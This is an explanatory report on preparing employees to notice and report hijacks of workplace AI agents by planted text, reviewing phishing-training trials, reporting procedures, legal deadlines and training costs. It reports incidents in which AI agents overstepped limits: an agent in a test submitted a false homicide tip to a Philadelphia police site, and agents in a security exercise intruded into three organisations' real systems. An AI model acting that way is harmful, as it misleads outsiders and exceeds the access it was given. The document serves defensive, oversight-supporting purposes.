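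A shutdown also interrupts legitimate work. If an agent stops halfway through a batch of 80 invoices, somebody has to know which ones it has finished and how to do the rest by hand. A department that can't work for an afternoon without its agent will resist even necessary shutdowns.

### Building the route before the course

All of this has to be in place before the first training session. Otherwise, the course will teach employees to report to an address nobody reads, and those who try it will stop reporting.

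Employees should have one route for reporting a suspected hijack, preferably the button or address they already use for phishing. A separate address for AI incidents would force them to classify the problem first, and a planted instruction in an email fits both categories. The phishing button usually forwards the email to the security team, so it may need a small change to let employees describe what the agent did. They should also have a phone number for urgent cases, and someone must answer it overnight or at weekends if agents run then. For the early months, the NCSC suggests the simpler option of running autonomous agents only in office hours until the controls have been shown to work.

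The employer should be careful about using AI to sort the reports, because they will contain text planted by attackers or lead to it. An agent that reads every report and has wide access is an attractive target. A model that can only assign each report a category is a much smaller risk.

A named person should be responsible for the reporting process, with a deputy to cover holidays. This person makes sure that somebody reads each report within an agreed time, that whoever sent it gets a reply, and that the contact details in the training material still work. In a small organization, this may be the office manager, who can call an outside IT firm. That is enough if the firm has agreed in advance to answer and has the passwords it needs to shut the agent down.

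Staff also need to know that reporting will not get them into trouble. The person who approved a bad request, or connected a tool without asking, usually knows most about what happened and has the most reason to stay silent. In a study by Lain and colleagues, the report button had a box for employees to tick if they had opened the link or attachment. Only 6% of those who fell for a simulated attack reported it immediately, and 96.3% of that group ticked the box. People who report seem to be mostly honest, and the difficulty is getting them to report at all. Some of the other 94% may have kept quiet out of embarrassment, but many probably never realised that anything was wrong.

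A "no blame" policy needs to define what it covers, since nobody will believe a promise that covers everything. An employer might promise that mistakes reported promptly will not lead to discipline or appear in a performance review, and exclude only deliberate misuse. Managers have to keep the promise in everyday conversation too, because even a joke in a team meeting about whoever let the agent email a client can weaken employees' trust in it.

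### Why a few reporters can protect many

Li and colleagues measured a noticing rate of 8.6% with a one-time notice, so any single employee is unlikely to notice a hijack. But planted text often reaches more than one person, for example through a mass email or a file in a shared folder, and the team needs only one report to remove it everywhere. If each of *n* exposed employees notices with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that half of those who notice also report it, which reduces the rate to 4.3%.

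| Employees exposed | Chance that someone notices | Chance that someone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 59% | 36% |
| 25 | 89% | 67% |
| 50 | 99% | 89% |

The reporting rate is the noticing rate multiplied by the share of noticers who report. Doubling that share therefore helps as much as doubling the noticing rate, and is probably easier. An easy reporting route and a friendly reply may get more people to report what they notice, whereas noticing stayed low in HAT-Lab even with an interrupting alert. The table also shows that having many employees doesn't help when an attack reaches only a few of them. If an attacker writes to one finance clerk, only that clerk can report it, and a firm with five exposed employees would hear about the attack one time in five.

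The assumption of independence is doubtful, because colleagues whose agents read the same planted text see much the same result. An inflated price that looks normal to one of them will look normal to most. Suppose that half of all hijacks leave a trace that 17.2% of people notice, and the other half leave no visible trace. The average noticing rate is still 8.6%, but the chance that someone notices is 42% with ten people exposed and 50% with 25. It cannot exceed 50% however many people are exposed, because nobody can notice the hijacks that leave no visible trace.

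Colleagues also influence whether people report. If a department has decided that the agent "just does that sometimes", nobody there will report the next oddity, and people who all see the same fault may each assume that somebody else has reported it. Conversation can also help, when one person's remark makes others go back and look. The percentages in the table are best treated as optimistic.

The phishing experiment shows that collective detection can work in a real company. About 10% of reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if attackers sent a phishing email to 100 employees, the company would receive 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. Employees also sent in 918 reports of real phishing in the last five months of the experiment. By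 searching for similar messages, the researchers traced 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, though 90% of those who reported anything did so six times or fewer. People who used computers frequently and for varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while those who used them only for repetitive tasks in one specialised program reported 7.6%. The second group may deserve extra attention if an employer gives it agents.

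False alarms were common but manageable. On average, reports were 68% accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Outside the exercise, employees reported 7,191 emails, of which about half were harmless and a third were spam. An automatic scanner handled most of them, leaving 689 for a person to decide on, or about 1.5 a day.

Reporting a hijack is harder than reporting phishing. An employee who reports a phishing email can see the attack and a button for reporting it. In a hijack, the employee sees at most a side effect and has to connect it with something the agent read. The closest match in the phishing experiment is the 6% who fell for the simulated attack and then reported it immediately, since they also had to realise that something had already gone wrong. The 4.3% in the table is similar but measures something different.

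The workload may also be different for reports about agents. At the phishing experiment's rate, 1,000 employees would produce about five reports a week. Reports about agents could be rarer, but an email scanner can't check them, and somebody may have to read a log for each one. An employer that expects many reports should plan for that time before encouraging staff to report whenever in doubt. Lain and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their results apply to very small organisations.

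### Legal deadlines

Employers must report some incidents to a regulator by a legal deadline. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes any security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person can therefore cause a breach, whether an attacker planned it or the agent mixed up two names. The employer has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The UK kept the 72-hour rule when it left the EU.

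Some organisations must report security incidents by a legal deadline. The EU's NIS2 directive mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The UK's 2018 regulations on network and information systems give operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident.

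Those deadlines applied at the end of 2025, when both the EU and the UK were planning to change them. The European Commission had proposed extending the data breach deadline to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk breaches, and the British government had introduced a bill that would require a first notice of security incidents within 24 hours. An employer should have a lawyer confirm the current rules for each country it works in before it writes a deadline into its procedure.

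The team can't wait to act until it knows whether an attacker was involved. It should record when the employee's report arrived, because a regulator may ask when the employer became aware. It should also pass any case that might involve personal data, on the same day, to whoever handles data protection. A report that sits in an inbox from Friday afternoon to Monday morning can use up most of a 72-hour reporting period.

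### The false tip in Philadelphia

Legal reporting deadlines mostly cover leaked data and disrupted services. An agent can also harm an outsider by sending false information, so an employer needs its own rule for how soon to tell the outsider. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, which did not involve an attacker, shows how long that notice can take.

On 18 July, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police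 say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

The police had not noticed the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then searched the site's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. The spam label prevented harm but also hid the incident, because nobody looks through spam for evidence that an AI system has misbehaved. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic listed the case as one of several kinds of unintended behaviour, all with minimal real-world impact. That describes the outcome fairly, but the outcome owed a lot to luck, since a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

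Outsiders often don't notice what an agent has done to them. In an earlier set of incidents, Claude models in a security exercise got into the real systems of three organisations because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left live internet access available. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic had contacted two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. An employer therefore can't rely on outside complaints to reveal that its agent has gone wrong, and since it holds the agent's log, it has to find the problem itself.

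Even a small employer can monitor outgoing actions such as submitting a form on somebody else's website. If the software lists all such actions, a person can read the day's list in a few minutes, and a murder tip would stand out. The 18th of July was a Saturday, when fewer people are usually at work to check. A month later, the NCSC suggested keeping early experiments to office hours, and that suggestion applies to tests like this one as well as to live work.

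The 81 days include two delays, the time until Anthropic discovered the tip and the time until it told the police. An organisation should record these separately in its own incidents because they have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the first, while the second depends on whether somebody has the authority to contact an outsider before the internal investigation ends. A reasonable rule is to send a brief notice within one working day of discovery, with the time and content of the message and a contact name, and to send the explanation later. The recipient can then delete or correct the false information even if nobody yet knows why the agent sent it.

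Outsiders could also trace such messages on their own if agents identified themselves. The NCSC encourages organisations to make agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing communications. If the tip had stated that an AI agent submitted it and given an address for complaints, the police could have reported the problem to Anthropic in July, provided somebody had read the tip. The software should add this information automatically, because a misbehaving agent may leave it out.

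Anthropic's main remedy afterwards was to cut live web access for its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). It also notified every government agency affected by the incidents. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic representatives met police officials. Few employers could do without web access altogether, but most could let their agents fill in forms on outside websites and have a person press "submit".

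## What trials of phishing training show

Very few studies have measured whether training makes people safer users of AI agents, so employers have to rely on evidence from the closest well-studied field, which is phishing. In both phishing and attacks on AI agents, a stranger writes text to exploit an employee's access, and the text arrives while the employee is busy with something else. In both cases, employers want training to reduce harmful actions and speed up reporting. Researchers have tested phishing training on tens of thousands of employees during their normal work, in some cases for more than a year.

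Phishing training usually relies on simulated phishing, in which the employer sends its own staff a fake phishing email, known as a lure, and records who clicks the link or enters a password. Embedded training takes anyone who fails straight to a page that explains the mistake. Many employers also require a general security course once a year.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The strongest evidence comes from UC San Diego Health, where Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing covering 19,789 employees (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

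The organisation randomly divided these employees into five groups of almost 4,000. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a lure. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise with questions, and its content was either generic or tailored to the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group, the control group, saw only an error message. Everyone received one lure a month from a set of ten, in an order that varied within each group, so that a run of easy emails would not look like learning.

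Employees who had completed the annual course in the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. Nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so a lasting benefit could also explain this result. But other studies have found that the benefits of such training fade, so the course more likely had little effect on clicking.

Embedded training helped only slightly. Across the ten lures, employees in the training groups failed an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. Ho and colleagues estimated a relative reduction of 9.5% after adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. The failure rates below are simple averages of the paper's figures for the ten lures.

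| What people saw after clicking | Average failure rate | Median time on the page | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message (control group) | 13.8% | – | – |
| Generic static page | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive page | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Tailored static page | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Tailored interactive page | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Training therefore prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 emails, while about 120 still occurred. The choice of lure affected click rates far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for an email about a supposed change to the vacation policy. The trained groups did no better than the control group on the vacation email. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

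One reason for the small effect is that many people in the training groups were never trained, because only those who clicked saw a training page. About 9,000 of the roughly 15,800 people in these groups ever saw one, and those who did rarely studied it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, though some sessions recorded as zero seconds may come from browsers that blocked the timing script. Employees completed only about 24% of sessions. Fatigue alone does not explain this low rate, because they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

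UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends that organisations concentrate on technical measures instead, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. But the trial counted clicks and did not examine whether training led people to report more phishing or report it faster. For users of AI agents, reporting matters at least as much as avoiding mistakes.

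### Does it help to finish the training?

Employees who had completed at least one interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who had received interactive training and never finished it. Completing the training may not have caused this difference. The organisation randomly assigned the training pages, but employees decided for themselves whether to complete them. Those who answered every question on a page they could close at once may have been unusually careful, and might have clicked less often even without training. The result therefore doesn't show that making everyone finish would reduce failures.

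Ho and colleagues argue that if finishing were only a sign of a careful person, people who finished a static page should also have done better later, and they did not. This is some evidence that the interactive exercise taught people something. However, employees only had to reach the button at the bottom to finish a static page, while the interactive page required an answer to every question, and half as many people finished its generic version. The people who finished the harder task may therefore have been more careful. Finishing several interactive sessions also brought no clear further gain. The researchers leave open whether the exercise caused the improvement, and only a trial that randomly assigns who must finish could settle it.

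With static pages, by contrast, each additional session an employee completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing a later phishing test. Only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so this may again reflect who they are rather than an effect of the training. The analysis adjusted for the number of earlier failures, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

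### A training page that backfired

The 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues, which showed that employees can detect phishing collectively, also tested embedded training. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half did not.

The group with training did worse than the untrained group. Its members clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, against 2,155. That is 27% more dangerous actions, or about one extra for every 100 emails sent. The specialist firm that designed the training page had followed the published advice on such training, but nobody had to read the page.

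Lain and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for an explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and fewer still remembered the page, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Similarly, in HAT-Lab, some people trusted AI more after seeing warnings that had failed to help them.

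The same experiment also tested warnings on top of each lure, with much better results. A third of the employees saw a short warning, another third saw a longer one that listed the suspicious features, and the rest saw none. The group without warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for the short warning and 893 for the long one. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. The company put warnings only on its own lures and not on the legitimate emails that a real filter would sometimes flag, so the effect in daily use would probably be smaller.

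### Reminders that worked as well as lessons

A later experiment tested which part of embedded training makes it effective. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company three lures in six weeks. They randomly assigned the employees to nine groups, which differed in whether people got a training page, when they got it, and whether it came with a warning or a reward.

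The table shows how often people who had failed at least one test failed again.

| After a failure, the employee got | Fell for two lures | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A training page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| A training page the next morning | 13.7% | 0% |
| A warning email and no training page at first | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| A training page at once and a warning email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

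Training helped this time, although the improvement from the immediate page is based on small numbers. About ten people in the untrained group fell for all three lures, compared with one in the group that got the page. The warning emails worked at least as well as the page and led to fewer repeat clicks. Adding the page to the warning made no significant difference.

Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little. Their interviews support this. Almost none of the interviewees had read the training page, often because they were short of time or realized from the first line that they had failed a test. A few had read it and already knew the rules, yet had fallen for all three lures. One person who processed email in bulk described the routine as "Next, next, next".

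However, the warning threatened employees with mandatory training if they failed again, and it also went to their managers. The researchers acknowledge that no group received a reminder without either a lesson or a threat. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from employees not wanting to look careless in front of their boss, and an employer that copied this method could discourage people from admitting mistakes.

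In the same study, waiting until the next morning to deliver the lesson did no harm. Promising a box of chocolates for correct reports did not increase reporting, and several interviewees said they considered reporting part of their job. Mandatory training after a second failure also brought no measurable improvement, but there were only three lures in total, so few people were left to measure it on.

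### Why the same people keep clicking

In every phishing programme, some people fail repeatedly. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined why, using records of 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had just clicked on a lure had a 20% chance of clicking on the next one, compared with 9% for those who had not.

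The gap might mean that clicking becomes a habit, but it could also arise if nobody's behaviour ever changed. Suppose half the staff are hasty and click on 20% of lures, while the other half are careful and click on 5%. Four out of five people who click on a given lure will be hasty, so the people who clicked will, as a group, click on the next one 17% of the time. The people who did not click include more of the careful half, so they will click on the next one about 12% of the time, which leaves a gap of about five points without anyone having formed a habit.

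Hydari and colleagues made two corrections to separate these explanations. First, they accounted for stable differences between employees by measuring how prone each person was to clicking, based on their response to the first recorded lure, their job, their department and the mix of emails they received. Second, they adjusted for each person's earlier record, which affects both the present click and the next one. They gave more weight to clicks that were surprising given that record and less to predictable ones, so that people who clicked and people who did not had similar histories on average.

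| Correction applied | How much a click raises the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| For past record only | 9.8 points |
| For both | 7.1 points |
| For stable differences only | 1.4 points |

The researchers' main estimate is 7.1 points, which they also treat as a likely upper limit because their measure of stable differences is imperfect. Their lower limit is 1.4 points. They say stable differences may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent habit, but that figure is based on the lower limit. Under their main estimate, the two corrections together remove only about 39% of the apparent habit.

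People who clicked and then saw a teaching page became 1.4 to 7.1 points more likely to click next time, and 0.8 points more likely to report. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, the study cannot show whether the page did any harm or whether these people would have done even worse without it.

The page's content seems to have mattered. With a plain page, a click raised the chance of another click by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points if the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that had led to the click, and 0.1 points if it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that included a copy of the email with its telltale signs marked did slightly worse than pages without one.

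Hydari and colleagues suggest that a simple script for reporting gives people something to do when time pressure leaves them little attention for judging whether a message is genuine. Annotations require people to remember the warning signs and look for them. At this university, people who had fallen for one phishing email were more likely to fall for the next, by 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasion tactics and by 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones.

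Urging people to report phishing is therefore a promising message for a training page, but it is not yet proven. The university did not assign pages at random, and there were only 17 combinations of email and page. For example, pages about emotions followed only emails that played on curiosity, and repeat clicking was lower after those emails anyway. There is a similar weakness in the finding that people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page did worse than those who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues think that a friendly page with no consequences may embolden people, but the slower readers may just have been worse at recognising phishing.

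### The evidence in favour of training

Until about 2021, most research was encouraging. The review *Don't click* (Jampen et al., 2020) found that researchers agreed on many questions about the usefulness of anti-phishing training. Much of that agreement came from laboratory studies, in which volunteers played an office worker or sorted genuine emails from fake ones. The volunteers usually did better after training and still remembered the lessons at least several days later.

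*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), the largest attempt to combine the evidence, pooled 69 studies of security training of all kinds. It reports results as *d*, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people divided by the normal spread of scores. Overall, *d* was 0.75, a fairly large effect. For knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour, it was 1.02, so an average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people.

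For behaviour, *d* fell to 0.36, meaning the average trained person did better than about 64% of untrained people, and the result was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.80, which includes both no effect and a large one, so Prümmer and colleagues go too far in calling this a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is still clearly weaker than the evidence on knowledge. Some of it is also not very direct, because the 33 studies of behaviour included some in which people reported on their own conduct, according to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog.

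*The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a Korean study of 7,089 organisations, found that those with more security training had fewer security incidents, the outcome employers care about most. Training may prevent incidents in ways that click counts don't measure, such as by speeding up reporting. But the study did not assign training at random, and organisations that spend generously on training probably also spend more on filters, updates and specialists, any of which could explain the difference.

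Some programmes have reported large improvements among their own participants. Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year as they received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. The emails' success rate halved within six months. Employee turnover also affected the results, which is a reason to train newcomers when they arrive rather than at the next annual round.

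### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measured. Training reliably improves scores on quizzes, where people know they are looking for phishing. At work, they are trying to get through their email. The repeat clickers Lain and colleagues interviewed could explain the warning signs well, but they weren't thinking about phishing when the email arrived.

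Laboratory volunteers also give training their full attention. Ho and colleagues mention one study whose participants spent 15 minutes on it, far longer than almost anyone at UC San Diego Health spent on a training page. Laboratory results show what training can do for people who take it in, while workplace trials also count employees who just close the page.

The trials also disagree partly because some lacked a control group. Without one, nobody can tell whether people have improved or the emails have become easier to spot. If UC San Diego Health had started with the vacation email and finished with the password email, its failure rate would have fallen by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. The halving that Tóth reports is a change over time measured without a control group, as are several older workplace results. A well-planned mix of emails reduces this problem, but eliminating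 it requires an untrained group that receives the same emails at the same time.

Even in trials with control groups, the results range from a clear benefit to some harm, and the time between test emails may be part of the reason. In the six-week experiment, where training helped most clearly, the emails came about two weeks apart. At UC San Diego Health they came about once a month, and the benefit was small. In the 15-month experiment they came about every two months, and the trained group did worse. Lain and colleagues suggest that falling for a test email makes people more alert for a few weeks, so they improve only on tests sent soon afterwards. The pattern fits this explanation, but it rests on three experiments that also differed in their training pages, emails and definitions of failure. Brief alertness also could not explain why training would make people do worse.

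### How fast the knowledge fades

Knowledge lasts longer than alertness, but it also fades. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues followed 409 employees of a German state surveying office after a mandatory tutorial of three to four hours on phishing, passwords and general security (*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, 2020). Employees judged whether screenshots of emails were genuine or fake. They were significantly better at this immediately after the tutorial and four months later, but not six months later.

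The researchers then gave different groups one of four reminders. A video and a set of interactive examples worked best. Six months later, people who had seen either one still did better than they had before the tutorial. The office decided to send both to all its staff every six months.

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education* (2022), addressed the gap between four and six months by testing students five months after a similar course, this time online. The course had taken nearly two hours on average to complete in a pilot. The students were still significantly better at telling genuine emails from fake ones than they had been before the course. Ho and colleagues cite this study and the German one as evidence that the benefit is gone after four to five months, which is more pessimistic than either study's results.

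Other findings suggest that the effects of training don't last as long. For *Effect of Information Security Training and Services on Employees' Compliance*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2018) ran a field experiment in Korea and counted how often employees opened spam. Training reduced the number, but for no longer than three months. The experiment measured what employees did at work, while the German studies measured what they could do when asked, so it isn't surprising that the change in behaviour faded sooner.

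None of these studies supports the yearly interval that most compliance courses use. People seem to remember what they learn from several hours of teaching for six months at most, and they may forget a shorter lesson sooner. But more frequent reminders are worth sending only if they change what people do, and the studies that found the longest-lasting effects did not test whether they do.

### What carries over to AI agents

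The clearest lesson for agent users is that people can know about an attack and still not think of it at the right moment. Phishing researchers found this among people who could recite the rules, and HAT-Lab participants were similarly absorbed in their tasks. A course on AI agents that ends with a quiz will probably produce good scores, but the scores will be poor evidence of whether employees check source documents when they are busy.

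People are also likely to close an optional page about agents, as they do with pages about phishing. Agent training also needs to be tested against a control group, because simulated hijacks differ in difficulty at least as much as phishing lures do. HAT-Lab participants, for example, noticed invented citations much more often than an inflated fare. An employer that tested employees with the fare in January and the citations in June could wrongly credit its training for the higher detection rate.

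The skills themselves carry over much less well to working with agents. Phishing training teaches people to judge a stranger's message by its sender, links and tone. An employee who has delegated the inbox to an agent may never see the message, only a summary or a request from a tool that the employer chose and that has usually been right. Employees can delete a suspicious email and lose little, but if they distrust everything an agent produces, they have to redo its work and may as well not use it.

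Embedded training is also harder to apply to agents, because it teaches people at the moment they make a mistake. When someone clicks on a phishing lure, the lesson can appear on the next screen. In many agent hijacks, the user does nothing wrong at that moment, and may do nothing at all. The nearest equivalent to a click is approving a request that should have been refused. Users make other mistakes earlier, by giving an agent too much access, or later, by using a result without checking it.

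There are also reasons to hope that agent training could do better than phishing training. Employees at UC San Diego Health had heard about phishing for years, so they had little to learn from another page about it. Many people who use agents do not know that their agent can take instructions from an email, so they can learn more from a first lesson. Some of the advice also requires a single decision instead of constant alertness. An employee who disconnects the payroll folder is still protected after forgetting the course. The phishing trials measured vigilance against successive emails and did not test one-time decisions like this.

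On the other hand, real and simulated phishing attempts give people regular practice and remind them of their training. Real agent hijacks are probably so rare for any one user that the knowledge could fade with nothing to refresh it. The fading times from the phishing studies may therefore be too long for agent users, and the 1.7-point benefit could be too low or too high. Neither figure belongs in a business case for any format of agent training.

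## Choosing between a short briefing and a full programme

A short briefing is a single session or page that takes up to about 15 minutes and teaches a few actions. A full programme is a planned series of courses, exercises and tests that continues through the year. No published study appears to have compared the two formats for people who use AI agents. Li and colleagues suggest that future research use HAT-Lab to follow employees for weeks or months and measure the lasting effects of training. For now, employers have to choose based on indirect evidence, cost and judgement.

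### The closest studies

The best evidence for a very short lesson comes from *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025), a randomised trial with 151 adults in the United States. Half got a three-minute lesson on thinking a problem through before using AI and checking important AI output against an independent source. The other half got one of the same length on software updates, backups and passwords. Everyone then took the same 18-question test. The group with the AI lesson scored 65.3% and the other group 57.4%, a difference of about 1.4 questions.

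Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so people can evidently learn something in three minutes. But they took the test right after the lesson, and some answers earned credit for principles that only one group had just learned. The test was also a questionnaire, so nobody had to supervise an agent or deal with a hijacked one.

The results by topic are more useful to a trainer. On questions about verifying information, the scores were 54.4% with the AI lesson and 43.4% without it. On questions about recognising AI-enabled threats, they were 62.0% and 57.8%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With only eighteen questions across five topics, these results are tentative, but they suggest that a short lesson should teach people to check information and spend less time on detecting attacks.

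The nearest example of longer teaching is a classroom activity for cybersecurity students at the University of Washington Tacoma. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes about skills, which are add-ons that give an agent standing instructions in plain language. The students examined three skills that were useful and contained harmless code, but whose instructions or settings gave the agent too much authority. One saved users from repeated confirmations by telling the agent to treat related actions as already approved.

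Students wrote down whether they would approve the skill, require changes or reject it. They then ran a security scanner, which flagged the risky part, and reconsidered their decision. The teachers noticed that students needed help to look beyond the code and ask what they would be authorising the agent to do.

Eleven of the 22 students completed surveys before and after the activity, and their confidence in their ability to evaluate skills rose. This is weak evidence that they improved, because confidence did not predict noticing in HAT-Lab and the activity had no control group. The students had also taken a security course, unlike most office staff. The exercise is still worth using with employees who connect new tools to agents, and Wen and colleagues have published all the materials.

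### What a briefing can do and what a programme adds

A briefing can tell employees a few actions to take and how to report problems, and it can reach everybody in the week a new agent is introduced. People new to the subject probably learn more in the first ten minutes of training than in any later ten. A briefing can also get people to change a setting on the spot.

Staff also prefer short sessions. In a survey of human resources and accounting staff reported in *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns* (2025), 16 preferred sessions of 30 to 60 minutes and only 5 wanted more than an hour. People don't always learn most from the format they like best, but they will stop paying attention to a course they resent.

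A full programme lets employees practise, which a briefing can't. It can give a recruiter a doctored CV to assess and a finance clerk an invoice with new bank details, and repeat these exercises three months later. In interviews for the same study, accounting staff particularly valued hands-on exercises in which they had to make decisions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further elements that need more than one session. Employees would regularly do their underlying task without AI to keep the skill they need to judge an agent's work. A recruiter who hasn't read a stack of CVs for a year may be a poor judge of a shortlist. Employees would also learn to recognise when their attention is flagging. The paper adds that nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit from its output being approved. Employers have to arrange this through job design rather than training.

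A year-long programme costs more than a short briefing because it is meant to produce lasting change, but the evidence for a programme is weakest on that point. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of earlier work, reports moderate confidence that interactive exercises improve engagement and short-term performance, but only limited confidence in long-term effects. The review also notes that completion rates measure compliance with a training policy, so a vendor's figure of 98% completion is not evidence that staff behave differently.

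### Prompts at the moment of risk

A third option is to have the software show the lesson when an employee is about to do something risky. People who know a rule often don't think of it in time, and a reminder at that moment deals with this problem, which neither a briefing nor a full programme solves. In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* found that they could describe how their oversight had slipped but might not recognise it while it was happening.

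Research on other security habits gives this option some support. *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) cites earlier findings that instruction inside a task can improve attention and retention more than separate training, and that warnings people must acknowledge work better than passive ones. When Li and colleagues asked HAT-Lab participants what would make them feel safer, 61.1% chose real-time warnings and 55.8% chose periodic reminders. But some participants who missed an attack had trusted AI more because of the warnings, so making users feel safer is a doubtful goal.

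Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues (2026, *TrainShield*) built a browser extension that teaches users as they browse. It looks for signs of a phishing page and for sensitive data, such as a card number, that the user is about to submit. When it finds something, it interrupts with a multiple-choice question written by a language model, then explains why it intervened, what could have gone wrong and how to avoid the risk next time. Users can postpone the lesson and can still send the data after completing it.

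Eighteen people from a company and a university computer science department tried the extension for about two weeks and rated it from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.22 for making them more aware of risks, 4.17 for its approach compared with traditional training, and 3.78 for the relevance and clarity of its questions. Some testers couldn't see how a question related to the action it had blocked.

These are users' own opinions from a small trial without a control group, and Pizzenti and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show any change in behaviour. TrainShield also doesn't cover agents. Its designers accept false alarms because each one is still a chance to learn, but over a year the false alarms would probably lead people to click through the lessons without reading them.

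For agents, an employer can avoid the detection problem by tying prompts to events that software can identify with certainty, such as when an employee connects a new tool, lets an agent send email for the first time, or approves a message to an address the company has never written to. The prompt can be a single question, like "Did you ask for this to be sent?" These prompts won't help with an inflated price or a missing email, because there is no identifiable event to trigger them.

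### What the time costs

These figures show the staff time each format would take at an employer with 2,000 employees.

| Format | Time per employee each year | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-minute briefing | 10 minutes | 333 |
| Four three-minute reminders | 12 minutes | 400 |
| Briefing and reminders | 22 minutes | 733 |
| Two-hour programme | 2 hours | 4,000 |

The figures don't include writing the material, paying a supplier or chasing people who haven't attended. A prompt in the software that takes ten seconds to answer would also use about 1,400 hours a year if every employee saw it once each working day, and under 280 if they saw it once a week.

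To compare returns, suppose each employee gives an agent eight tasks a day for 250 days a year, and one task in 100,000 leads to a hijack. The employer's agents would then suffer 40 hijacks a year. If one employee has a chance to notice each hijack, every percentage point that training adds to the noticing rate catches 0.4 more hijacks a year.

A briefing that added one point would take about 830 hours per extra hijack caught (333 ÷ 0.4). A programme that added two points would take 5,000 hours per extra hijack caught (4,000 ÷ 0.8), or roughly three years of one person's work. Choosing the programme over the briefing would take 3,667 more hours to catch another 0.4 hijacks, or about 9,200 hours for each.

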